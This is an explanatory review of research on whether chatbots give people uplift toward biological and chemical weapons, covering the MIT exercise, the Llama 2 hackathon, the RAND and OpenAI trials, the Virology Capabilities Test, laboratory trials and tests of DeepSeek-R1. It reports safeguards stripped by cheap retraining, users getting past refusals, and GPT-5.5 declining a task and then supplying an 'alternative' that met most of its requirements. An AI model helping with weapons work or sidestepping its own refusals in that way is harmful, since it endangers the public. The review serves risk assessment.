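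The agent produced plans for four of the 11 requests, or 36 per cent, but with so few requests the plausible range is about 15 to 65 per cent. The list mixed drugs with weapons, so the figure doesn't show how often the agent would refuse either kind of request. The paper's main text gives no assessment of whether the four plans were correct. When the researchers asked the same agent to plan the synthesis of a common sweetener, it left out part of the molecule. The misuse test is mainly evidence that the agent would attempt such requests, and the evidence of its ability comes from the harmless reactions.

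Boiko and colleagues ended their paper by urging OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, DeepMind and Anthropic to put the greatest possible effort into safety. They withheld their data, code and prompts. In December 2023, *Nature* published the peer-reviewed version, *Autonomous chemical research with large language models*, which moved the misuse test to the supplementary material. The researchers wrote there that they would release everything only after the United States had developed regulations for AI and its scientific uses. In the meantime, they gave the journal's reviewers access to the system and published a simpler version. The Illinois hacking group later withheld its prompts too, but at OpenAI's request.

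### An hour in an MIT classroom, June 2023

*Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of chatbots that anyone could open in a browser. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) course called Safeguarding the Future, three groups of three or four students and instructors, none with graduate-level scientific training, had an hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. They used GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Bing, Google's Bard and several open-source models, and could also use ordinary search engines on their own devices.

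Within the hour, the chatbots named four viruses of concern, pointed the groups to published laboratory methods and suggested how someone without laboratory skills might get others to do the work. Two groups got past occasional refusals, and the third met none.

Soice and colleagues concluded that chatbots would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists credibly identified such agents. Their evidence is limited for such a broad conclusion. In their methods section, they call the work a "qualitative classroom exercise", with no repeated prompts or detailed records, and the findings rest on what each group reported at the end of the hour. The participants had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics, so they were not typical beginners. The chatbots omitted an essential requirement for making one of the viruses.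 The researchers accepted that chatbots could not yet take a non-expert through the whole process, but attributed this mostly to scientists' limited knowledge of which viruses would cause a pandemic.

The researchers published their pilot exercise because they found the results worrying enough to justify a warning. They recommended that outside specialists test new models for biological risks before release, that companies screen all the DNA they make to order, and that developers remove the most dangerous publications from training data. By their preliminary estimate, these publications made up less than 1 per cent of the biomedical papers in the PubMed database.

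### Llama 2 with and without its safeguards, October 2023

An overlapping team from MIT and the nonprofit SecureBio then tested a model with its safeguards removed. Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, used the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, at the time the largest language model with public weights. They compared Meta's chat version, which they called Base, with Spicy, a version an outside developer had retrained to answer without refusing. The retraining cost about $200, compared with an estimated $5 million for the original training. The team spent about $20 more training Spicy on virology papers, which made no appreciable difference.

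The seventeen participants ranged from non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. They had one to three hours to find out how to obtain a historical pandemic virus, which the researchers chose because existing immunity would probably stop it from spreading today. They questioned both models and could also search the web.

The researchers told the participants to be completely open about their pretended malicious aims. A future model with excellent safeguards would refuse any openly malicious request, and Base could stand in for that model because it already refused nearly all of them. Eleven of the 17 participants followed the instruction closely.

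Spicy rarely refused to help. The researchers privately listed the key information needed along several routes to the virus and checked participants' chat records against the list. No participant found everything needed for any route, though one came very close. When the researchers asked Spicy for the pieces that participants had missed, it supplied every one, and they could get through the easiest route in about 30 minutes. But they knew what to ask and which answers to ignore. Spicy was much less useful to people who did not already have some of the knowledge, and participants lost a lot of time to references and facts it had invented.

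The comparison between Base and Spicy shows that cheap retraining can remove the protection that refusals provide. It can't show what Spicy added to a web search, because every participant had both Spicy and web search. All but one said that Spicy was much more helpful than Base, but this is weak evidence of how useful Spicy was, because Base refused nearly everything.

Gopal and colleagues thought that openly releasing existing models arguably did not yet do more harm than good, but that releasing future models would. They proposed making developers liable for catastrophic damage that results from releasing a model's weights or failing to secure them, and requiring them to carry insurance for it.

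Meta seems not to have replied publicly to the study. The month before, at a forum on AI for US senators, Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, had made a similar claim, that engineers had got Llama 2 to explain how to make a biological weapon. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, countered by showing that the same information was available through a Google search, according to *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims Left Capitol Hill Attendees* (Jain, 2024). Meta could not have recalled the copies of Llama 2 that people had already downloaded.

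### Why the early studies could not show uplift

Zuckerberg's point applies to all three early studies. None could measure uplift because none measured how well people did without a model. Every group in the MIT class had chatbots, every hackathon participant had Llama 2, and the chemistry study tested an agent and had no human participants.

In the invented test, 27 of the 100 volunteers who had access to the chatbot Alder opened the safe, compared with 30 in the search-engine group. Without the second group, the 27 successes could have been mistaken for evidence that Alder helped. The two groups also need to be similar, so researchers assign people to them at random.

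Gopal and colleagues anticipated the objection that the information was already online. They argued that a model still saves effort by summarising difficult papers, answering follow-up questions and helping people judge whether an idea is feasible, and that people are more likely to attempt things that look easy.

This reply is reasonable, but its two claims need different evidence. A trial with a control group can measure whether a model saves effort, as OpenAI's did. It is much harder to find out whether less effort would lead more people to attempt an attack. Participants in a trial attempt the task because researchers ask them to, so even a perfect trial could miss this effect.

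### RAND's planning exercise, January 2024

RAND ran the first trial in this area to include an internet-only group. In an interim report, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2023) found that models could produce worrying text about biological attacks, but left the practical effect to future research. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) gave the full results. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, and each wrote a plan for one of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a chatbot that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a second chatbot, LLM B. RAND assigned the teams at random and did not name the two models, which were available in summer 2023. Each team had seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person.

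Four biology experts and four security experts then graded the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), discussed their disagreements and graded them again. RAND combined the score for biological feasibility, B, with the score for operational feasibility, O, by taking their geometric mean:

V = √(B × O)

This viability score, V, penalises plans with uneven scores. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, for a viability of 2.37; an ordinary average would be 2.88. The viability scores of the 12 teams were as follows:

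| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with a chatbot averaged 3.30, 0.22 points below the teams without one. If chatbots made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 64 per cent of the time (p = 0.64). RAND rated none of the plans satisfactory.

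With only four teams in the control group, this null result leaves a lot open. A 95 per cent interval calculated from the scores in the table runs from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to 0.8 points better. Mouton and colleagues say that they could have detected a change of about 1 point, and that detecting a change of 0.22 would have taken ten times as many teams. (The usual square-root rule suggests about 20 times as many.)

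The smallest observed gap that would have counted as statistically significant was roughly 1 point, so RAND's experiment would have missed a true gain of exactly 1 point about half the time. For an 80 per cent chance of detection, the true gain would have had to be around 1.4 points, or 40 per cent of the control group's average. The experiment could have detected a large improvement in people's plans from using a chatbot, but probably not a modest one.

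Differences between teams seem to have mattered more than access to a chatbot. RAND ran three extra teams in scenario 3, all with a chatbot. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third was skilled at getting past safeguards but had no background in biology or operations, and it scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Judging from its chat logs, it seems to have done well by reading the scientific literature carefully, not by using the chatbot. Its score is not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded its plan and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

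RAND's teams used chatbots with their safeguards on. LLM A refused many detailed questions, so its users often went back to Google. LLM B answered more freely, but checking its answers took time. The scores therefore reflect the models' refusals as well as their knowledge. RAND did not test a model without safeguards, the case that worried Gopal and colleagues, and the hackathon had no internet-only group. As a result, neither study could show whether a modified Llama 2 gave people an advantage over using the internet alone.

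Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the abilities of the models they tested, but a non-significant difference among 12 teams is not enough to support that conclusion. Elsewhere in the report, they write more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk". Walsh (2024) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may have overstated its results when it said that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack by a non-state actor, since the study looked only at planning.

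Planning may not be the main obstacle. The terrorism database that RAND cites records 209,706 attacks in 50 years, of which 36, or about 0.02 per cent, used biological weapons (the report prints a much smaller percentage, apparently by mistake). The median death toll of those 36 attacks was zero. However, in a later RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, other researchers argued that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons (Brent and McKelvey, 2025).

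### OpenAI's trial with 100 people, January 2024

Six days after RAND announced its results, OpenAI, the developer of GPT-4, published a larger trial of its own in *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024). OpenAI cited the MIT exercise, the hackathon and the RAND study. It accepted that people could get models like GPT-4 to share information related to biological threats, and tested whether this improved on what they could find online. OpenAI presented the trial as an early version of a warning system for its own models, not as a reply to any one study, but the trial addressed the gap that the early outside work had left.

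OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 people with at least one university course in biology. It randomly assigned 25 people in each group to use the internet alone and 25 to use GPT-4 as well. The biologists given GPT-4 used a special version that answered dangerous questions directly, while those in the other group used the ordinary version. Everyone had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. The tasks involved different agents so that nobody would learn a complete method. The biosecurity firm Gryphon Scientific wrote the tasks, and the expert graders did not know who had used the model.

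On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy by 0.88 points and the students' by 0.25. It raised completeness, or how many of the necessary details an answer included, by 0.82 points for the biologists and 0.41 for the students. OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift" and reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It also cautioned that completeness might have risen only because models write longer answers, since people searching the web do not always write down every detail they find.

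The lack of significance depends partly on OpenAI's use of a Bonferroni correction. This divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests, because running many tests produces some positive results by chance. If OpenAI counted every combination of five measures, five tasks and two groups, there were 50 tests and the threshold was 0.001. With 25 people in each arm, only a very large effect is likely to meet that threshold. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

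Relying on total accuracy would also be questionable unless OpenAI had chosen it as the main measure in advance. But the company points out that missing a real danger could do much more harm than a false alarm, and a Bonferroni correction protects only against false alarms. The trial probably detected a small advantage for biologists using an unrestricted GPT-4, though its size is very uncertain. OpenAI also admitted it did not know how large a gain would be dangerous.

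The biologists gained more than the students, but they also had the version of the chatbot that did not refuse, so the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of removing safeguards. About 10 per cent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with 1 per cent of the biologists', and some students spent considerable time trying to get around the safeguards.

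In the trial, OpenAI also found no sign that people with GPT-4 finished faster or found the tasks easier, which is some evidence against Gopal and colleagues' claim that models save effort. One reason may be that searching was already easy, as OpenAI was surprised by how much dangerous material was online. The model also had no web browsing or other tools, which may have made it less useful. Even the students had some training in biology, so the result may not apply to complete beginners.

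OpenAI suggested that its unrestricted model, larger sample and different tasks might explain why it saw a gain when RAND did not. The two results may not conflict, because RAND's data are consistent with a wide range of effects. Neither trial involved laboratory work. Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, noted the focus on written tasks when it announced further work with OpenAI. The project was to study how models that handle more than text might make it easier for non-experts to create a biological threat.

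## The Virology Capabilities Test

In April 2025, researchers from SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety (another US nonprofit), the MIT Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They used it to compare chatbots with working virologists on practical laboratory problems, which neither RAND nor OpenAI had done. OpenAI's o3 scored about twice as high as the average expert. The result started an argument about whether a model that answers such questions well can help an untrained person do the work, and researchers have since tested that directly.

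### How the test works

Laboratory work on viruses often goes wrong for reasons that no published paper explains. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, many of which include an image. Seth Donoughe of SecureBio told TIME magazine that a typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and the test-taker has to identify the most likely cause (Chow, *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears*). The researchers developed the questions with 57 virologists, who based many on problems in their own experiments and tried to make the answers hard to find with a search engine. The questions cover methods that could be used for either research or misuse, but leave out overtly hazardous material.

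Each question lists statements, usually four to ten, and an answer counts only if it includes every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Someone guessing at random would be right about 6 per cent of the time with four statements (1 in 2⁴) and about 0.1 per cent of the time with ten (1 in 2¹⁰).

Giving credit only for fully correct answers also lowers the scores of people who know a lot. Suppose a question has five statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is p⁵, so a score of 22 per cent corresponds to judging 74 per cent of statements correctly, and a score of 44 per cent to judging 85 per cent correctly. In this illustrative case, a moderate advantage on individual statements can double the final score.

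The experts answered questions in their own sub-fields that they had not written or reviewed. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. Their average score of 22.1 per cent therefore reflects what specialists can do alone in limited time. In a real laboratory, they could consult colleagues or run another experiment.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 per cent. o3 outscored 94 per cent of the experts when compared with each on the questions that expert had been given. *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), an AI Frontiers commentary co-written by Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, puts o3 in the 95th percentile. Among older models, it reports that GPT-4o outperformed 53 per cent of the experts, Gemini 1.5 Pro 67 per cent and OpenAI's o1 89 per cent.

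Deployed models had this capability months before anyone published evidence of it. The June 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 26.9 per cent, above the expert average, and had been available to the public for about ten months when the results came out. The October 2024 version scored 33.6 per cent.

### From good answers to a weapon

Hendrycks's commentary on these scores treats the risk of a biological attack as depending on how many people have the skills, how many of them want to cause harm, and how severe the harm would be. Only a few hundred people have trained at the top virology programmes. The commentary argues that if hundreds of millions can get the same skills from a chatbot, the probability of a deliberate release rises by orders of magnitude.

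The argument is weak where it assumes that someone who can get a good answer from a chatbot has the skill. The user still has to know what to ask, recognise a wrong answer and carry out the right one by hand. The commentary concedes that no freely available model could create and release a lethal virus for a user with no expertise. It argues that risk can rise long before models reach that point, which is true but does not show how much the risk has risen.

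In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, published by Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the VCT much more informative than two other widely used biology tests, because it is difficult and focuses on practical knowledge that people rarely write down. They still thought a high score was hard to interpret, because knowing how to fix a failed experiment is only one of the things an attacker would need. A model that does badly on such a test probably adds little risk, but one that does well may or may not add much.

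Ho and Berg identified two barriers to making biological weapons that the tests in use at the time barely assessed. The first is physical skill, which people learn by doing and written questions can't measure. The second is access to a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive to set up and hard to acquire without attracting attention. They regarded neither as decisive, since virologists don't seem to rank physical skill far above the other obstacles and quite a lot of people already have access to a laboratory. They concluded that the tests did not provide strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make such weapons, but did make it plausible enough to justify precautions.

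The VCT's creators do not seem to disagree much with the critique by Ho and Berg, who thanked several of them for comments on it. In *2025 in Review* (February 2026), Mueller and Donoughe, two of SecureBio's leaders, called it an open question how scores on such tests translate into real-world risk.

### How the developers answered

The researchers had sent their results to the major AI companies months before publishing them. Chow reports what each company then said or did:

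- OpenAI told TIME that it had released o3 and a smaller model, o4-mini, with new safeguards against biological misuse. In a thousand hours of adversarial testing, it said, these had flagged and blocked 98.7 per cent of unsafe conversations about biology.
- xAI, Elon Musk's company, acknowledged the research in a risk framework it published in February 2025. The framework said that xAI would "potentially utilize" some safeguards for virology questions.
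- Anthropic had included results from the test in recent system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models), but had not proposed specific measures in response.
- Google declined to comment.

OpenAI gave the most concrete answer, but it addressed safeguards rather than the model's ability, which the company did not dispute. A miss rate of 1.3 per cent means the safeguards miss about one unsafe conversation in 77. That could matter if a determined user kept trying, although OpenAI says it may suspend the accounts of people who misuse its models. xAI committed itself to very little. By June, Ho and Berg had found no published information on whether xAI had tested its models for biological risks.

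Hendrycks told TIME that it would be reckless for companies not to have good safeguards within six months. He wanted them to limit unfiltered virology help to vetted researchers. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, thought self-regulation would not be enough, because the less careful companies could do nothing. He called for mandatory testing before release.

### Stricter safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI

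Within three months, both Anthropic and OpenAI had released a model under stricter biological safeguards. Anthropic was first, releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy sets this level for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic added automatic filters that check users' requests and the model's answers for a narrow range of weapons-related content, monitoring for attempts to get around the filters, and more than 100 security controls to prevent theft of the model's weights. It described these measures as a precaution because it had not determined that Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protection, but could no longer clearly rule that out.

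The system card for Opus 4 uses SecureBio's 22.1 per cent on the VCT as a warning threshold, though Anthropic's announcement does not mention the test. But the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, had also exceeded that threshold, and Anthropic had released it without ASL-3 protection. Anthropic reports that Opus 4 did only slightly better, so the VCT score can't explain why the two models were treated differently. A more likely influence was Anthropic's own trial of whether the model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, which researchers at Scale AI and SecureBio later described as contributing to the decision. The company had also begun preparing the safeguards before it knew how Opus 4 would perform, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025).

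The system card calls the VCT "saturated" because even the older model beat the experts. Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, because the best score at the time was 43.8 per cent. They were using the word in a different sense. Anthropic could no longer use the test to show that a model was safely below expert level, but could still use it to distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

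A month later, OpenAI said in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it expected upcoming models to reach the "High" level in its risk framework, meaning that they could give novices with basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. It did not mention the VCT, but it identified help with laboratory troubleshooting, which the VCT tests, as potentially risky in the wrong hands, and said it would train its models to withhold such detail from the general public. OpenAI still placed o3 below the High level, even though o3 had outscored nearly all the experts. This is consistent with its definition of High, which concerns help to novices rather than how a model ranks among specialists.

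On 17 July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and use other software, and treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first OpenAI product with this rating, and took the rating to mean that the model could help novices create biological or chemical threats. But OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) says that the company had no definitive evidence of this and applied the rating as a precaution, because its earlier models had been close to the threshold and the new one was a little better.

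The system card cites an outside assessment by SecureBio that partly used the VCT. SecureBio gave the agent 15 questions that o3 usually got wrong and 10 that it got right. The agent did no better than o3 on either set. It did better on a different SecureBio test that rewards thorough searching of the scientific literature, where it answered four of ten questions correctly and o3 averaged 1.5. Seven other experts who tried the agent rated it highly, but found errors that could lead a partly trained person to waste months of work and thousands of dollars.

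OpenAI credits SecureBio with some of the evidence behind the High rating, but neither company presents the April result as the reason for its decision. The result may have added to the pressure on them, and it gave both a human score to compare their models with. In August 2026, OpenAI was still treating its new general-purpose models as High in biology.

### Novices with a computer

Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study that compared novices with and without chatbots on VCT questions and seven other sets of biology tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 2026). On the VCT, novices scored 5.1 per cent with the internet alone and 27.7 per cent, about 5.4 times as high, when they could also use several leading models. Experts averaged 22.2 per cent.

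This large effect comes from only ten people without a background in science or engineering, who alternated between answering the written questions with and without the models. Across all the tasks, Zhang and colleagues report that the models made novices 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy. They estimate that accuracy itself rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5 per cent to a little over 17 per cent.

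The models alone often did better than the novices using them. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so part of the gain may have come from passing on a model's answer. Zhang and colleagues also found that about 90 per cent of those with access to the models showed no sign of trouble with the safeguards. The study shows that untrained people could get expert-level answers from chatbots available in 2025. It involved no laboratory work, so it provides little evidence about whether they could have used those answers in a laboratory.

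### Novices in a laboratory

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which had announced joint work with OpenAI in 2024, ran a small pilot, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025). Ten employees with no laboratory experience tried to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1. Three of the five with o1 succeeded on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If o1 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in its favour about a quarter of the time. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and two without it had succeeded, though the paper gives the figure without o1 as three, which does not match its own counts. Staff helped participants who got stuck, so the success rates are probably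 higher than they would have been for people working alone.

The pilot was more useful for showing how chatbots fail in practice. An earlier version used a chatbot that could see and speak, and it repeatedly told people to press a red button on equipment that had none. Participants who used o1 did not have this problem, but complained that its long answers slowed them down.

In the summer of 2025, the research nonprofit Active Site ran a much larger trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They had eight weeks to attempt tasks modelled on the steps for making a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. Active Site randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with the companies' safety filters turned off. It chose these models partly for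 their high VCT scores. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report the outcome, and Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task:

| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
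| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Hong and colleagues chose the bottom row as their main measure before the trial began. Four people with the models and five without them completed all three core tasks, for a U of 0.79. With so few successes, the 95 per cent interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have cut the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without the models and 40 per cent with them. Because the tasks proved much harder, the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

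The other results suggest a small benefit. People with the models got further at 21 of the 22 tracked steps and grew cells successfully about six days sooner. A pooled analysis of all the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers devised this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. It still makes a very large effect on this kind of task unlikely, at least for beginners using mid-2025 models.

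The participants' inexperience helps explain the contrast with the fivefold gain on VCT questions. Beginners often don't know which details matter or how to describe them, as the experts who write VCT questions do. The models also frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the DNA assembly task, which beginners would have had trouble noticing. Four in ten participants with access to the models never uploaded an image. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, perhaps because a video can show hand movements that are hard to describe in words.

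The trial does not settle how much a model would help an attacker. Active Site supplied a working laboratory and materials, which removed one of the barriers that Ho and Berg had identified. But a real attacker could take longer than eight weeks, get help from other people and already have some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review published in September 2026, calls the evidence of uplift in laboratory tasks mixed and notes that the size of the uplift may depend on what users already know. No trial of this size has yet tested trained biologists in the laboratory.

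### SecureBio's tests in 2026

SecureBio has also moved from asking models questions to giving them practical tasks. Its *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes a test of three computer-based tasks, including writing instructions for a laboratory robot. Every model tested beat the median biologist with a doctorate on all three. The comparison somewhat favors the models because all the tasks involved programming, where the biologists most often fell behind. The models did worst on the one task that had no published method to follow.

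The robot task matters because a robot can replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack. SecureBio tried the task in a real laboratory with OpenAI's o4-mini, with a human assistant passing on photographs and error messages. All three runs assembled the DNA correctly. But SecureBio does not claim that AI has definitively made biological weapons easier to develop, because the test covers only a few of the many steps involved.

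In April 2026, before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave SecureBio a week to test it with the company's biological filters turned off. SecureBio found that the model scored 52.0 per cent on the VCT and outperformed every expert who had taken the test, which only Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. GPT-5.5 refused no VCT questions. It refused many requests in a set of protein design tasks, but the refusals were not always effective. On one task, it began every attempt by declining but still earned marks because it then described an "alternative" that met many of the original requirements. SecureBio thought the model's caution would probably limit its value to novices, and was more concerned about the help it might give experts with planning. SecureBio did not test how well the safeguards would withstand determined attempts to bypass them.

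The top VCT score had risen by only about 8 percentage points in a year. Ho and Berg noted that the problems were reaching the limits of expert consensus, so some of the remaining questions may have no answer that experts would agree on. Scores have also become harder to compare, because the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November for a newer model, uses only the questions without images and gives the full test as 279 questions, not 322. The report describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out biological misuse from start to finish.

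SecureBio is also less of an outsider than it was in April 2025. Mueller and Donoughe report that it now licenses its tests to several leading AI companies and has supplied them with data to make their models safer. The companies gain an expert check before release, which the public did not have for the models of 2024. But SecureBio now earns money from the developers it assesses, and it depended on OpenAI for access to GPT-5.5.

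## Company and academic tests of DeepSeek-R1

The companies behind the chatbots in the April 2025 virology comparison could add safeguards in response to the results. DeepSeek could do that only for its own R1 service, because it had released the model's weights on 20 January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use and change them.

The company's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports about twenty tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on many of them. The January version has no safety tests, though it briefly mentions a late stage of training meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful. The only effect of safety training it reports is a lower score on a test of factual knowledge in Chinese, where R1 scored 63.7 per cent but would have scored over 70 per cent if it had not learned to refuse certain questions. The paper gives no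 figures for how R1 responded to requests about weapons, so outsiders had to test this themselves. One of DeepSeek's American competitors was among the first to report results.

### Anthropic's tests, February to September 2025

Anthropic tested whether models would produce information about biological weapons that people cannot find on Google or easily find in textbooks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, that DeepSeek's model "did the worst of basically any model we'd ever tested" and had "absolutely no blocks whatsoever". He said he did not think that current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though they might be later that year or the next.

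Anthropic's next account was a little milder than Amodei's claim of "no blocks whatsoever". In a filing to the White House science office on 6 March, Anthropic (2025) wrote that R1 had answered most questions about biological weaponization, even when the wording made a malicious purpose clear. The company also wrote that R1 showed no direct capabilities relevant to national security, whereas one paragraph earlier it had described "concerning improvements" in the ability of its own Claude 3.7 Sonnet to support parts of biological weapons development.

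Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, gave the first detailed numbers in testimony to a House of Representatives committee on 25 June. Anthropic had tested both the original R1 and R1-0528, an updated version that DeepSeek released in late May. *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) gives the models' scores out of 100 on a set of evaluations about designing and acquiring pandemic pathogens. It also reports how often they refused to answer 24 expert-level questions about biological weaponization that specialists had rated as concerning.

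| Model | Score on pathogen tasks | Questions refused, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | about 17 | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | about 22 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 50 | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | over 80 | 12 or 13 |

One of the two Claude 4 models, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, refused 12 questions and the other refused 13, but Clark does not say which. R1-0528 refused 17 per cent, which, with only 24 questions, is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 36 per cent. The difference from the Claude models is still probably real. If the models were equally likely to refuse, gaps this large would occur by chance only about 1.5 per cent of the time for the model with 13 refusals, and 3 per cent for the one with 12.

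In written answers to committee members in September, Clark repeated the refusal figures and added that the R1 models lacked capabilities that would create "materially new national security risks" (Clark, 2025, *Questions for the Record*). This is the clearest case so far of a difference between a model's willingness to answer dangerous questions and its ability to help cause harm. R1-0528 answered five-sixths of the dangerous questions, but the company that reported this did not think the answers added much to the danger.

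A model that refuses more often can still give more help. If the pathogen score were the chance that an answer is useful, R1-0528 would give useful answers to about 18 per cent of the questions (20/24 × 0.22). Sonnet 4 would do so for between 37 and 40 per cent (11/24 or 12/24 × 0.80), despite refusing three times as often. These figures are only illustrative, because the two tests measured different things.

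Clark also reports one contrary result. On the hardest questions in one evaluation of biological weaponization, a subject on which R1 rarely refused, both R1 and the Claude models outperformed human experts, and R1 outperformed the newest Claude models. Clark calls this "an interesting exception" and does not explain it. R1 may have had more knowledge of the subject. But if Anthropic ran Claude with its safeguards on and counted refusals as wrong answers, that alone could have put Claude behind. Without knowing the cause, it is hard to say how much weight to give the exception.

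The two Claude 4 models failed to refuse 11 and 12 of the 24 questions, a result that got less attention than it deserved. In a question to Clark, Representative Haley Stevens said that American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". Clark gave the figures in a written answer but did not correct her. The test may have overstated how often the released version of Opus 4 would answer, because Anthropic released it with separate filters that block some weapons-related answers, and Clark does not say whether they were on during the test.

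Clark also does not say whether Anthropic tested R1 through DeepSeek's own service or on a downloaded copy. DeepSeek later published data showing that test results can differ greatly between the two.

### A competitor with a policy to promote

Anthropic sells models that compete with R1, and it published these results while asking for tighter controls on the chips available to Chinese developers. Shortly before the interview, Amodei had argued in an essay that DeepSeek's releases made export controls more important. The Anthropic filing asked the government to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for sale to China. In September, after giving the refusal figures, Clark called on Congress to keep DeepSeek from the infrastructure "it needs to surpass U.S. AI developers".

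The recommendation doesn't fit the finding well, because fewer chips might delay a more capable successor to R1 but would not make R1 refuse any requests. A requirement to test models and publish the results would have addressed the problem more directly. Clark also asked Congress to strengthen the government's ability to test models, including foreign ones. He noted that DeepSeek, unlike the major American developers, had not published a policy committing it to test for dangerous capabilities.

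Both parts of the finding suited Anthropic commercially, since they made R1 look less safe and less capable than Claude. But Anthropic also said that R1 posed no materially new risk and that its own models answered about half of the same questions. A company trying only to raise the alarm would be unlikely to volunteer either point. These admissions make the account more believable, but they don't provide a way to check it.

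Anthropic has not published the 24 questions. Clark defends this kind of secrecy by arguing that developers could otherwise prepare their models for the test. Publishing expert-level questions about weaponization would also be risky. But outsiders cannot tell how Anthropic chose the questions, what it counted as a refusal or whether R1's answers were correct. Anthropic could have had a government institute or a nonprofit repeat the test in confidence, since anyone with enough computing power could run the same weights.

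OpenAI had also warned the White House about DeepSeek, mostly on political and economic grounds. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic raise alarm over China's Deepseek* points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic mentioned that free models like R1 could threaten its business of selling access to proprietary ones. Google's response did not mention DeepSeek.

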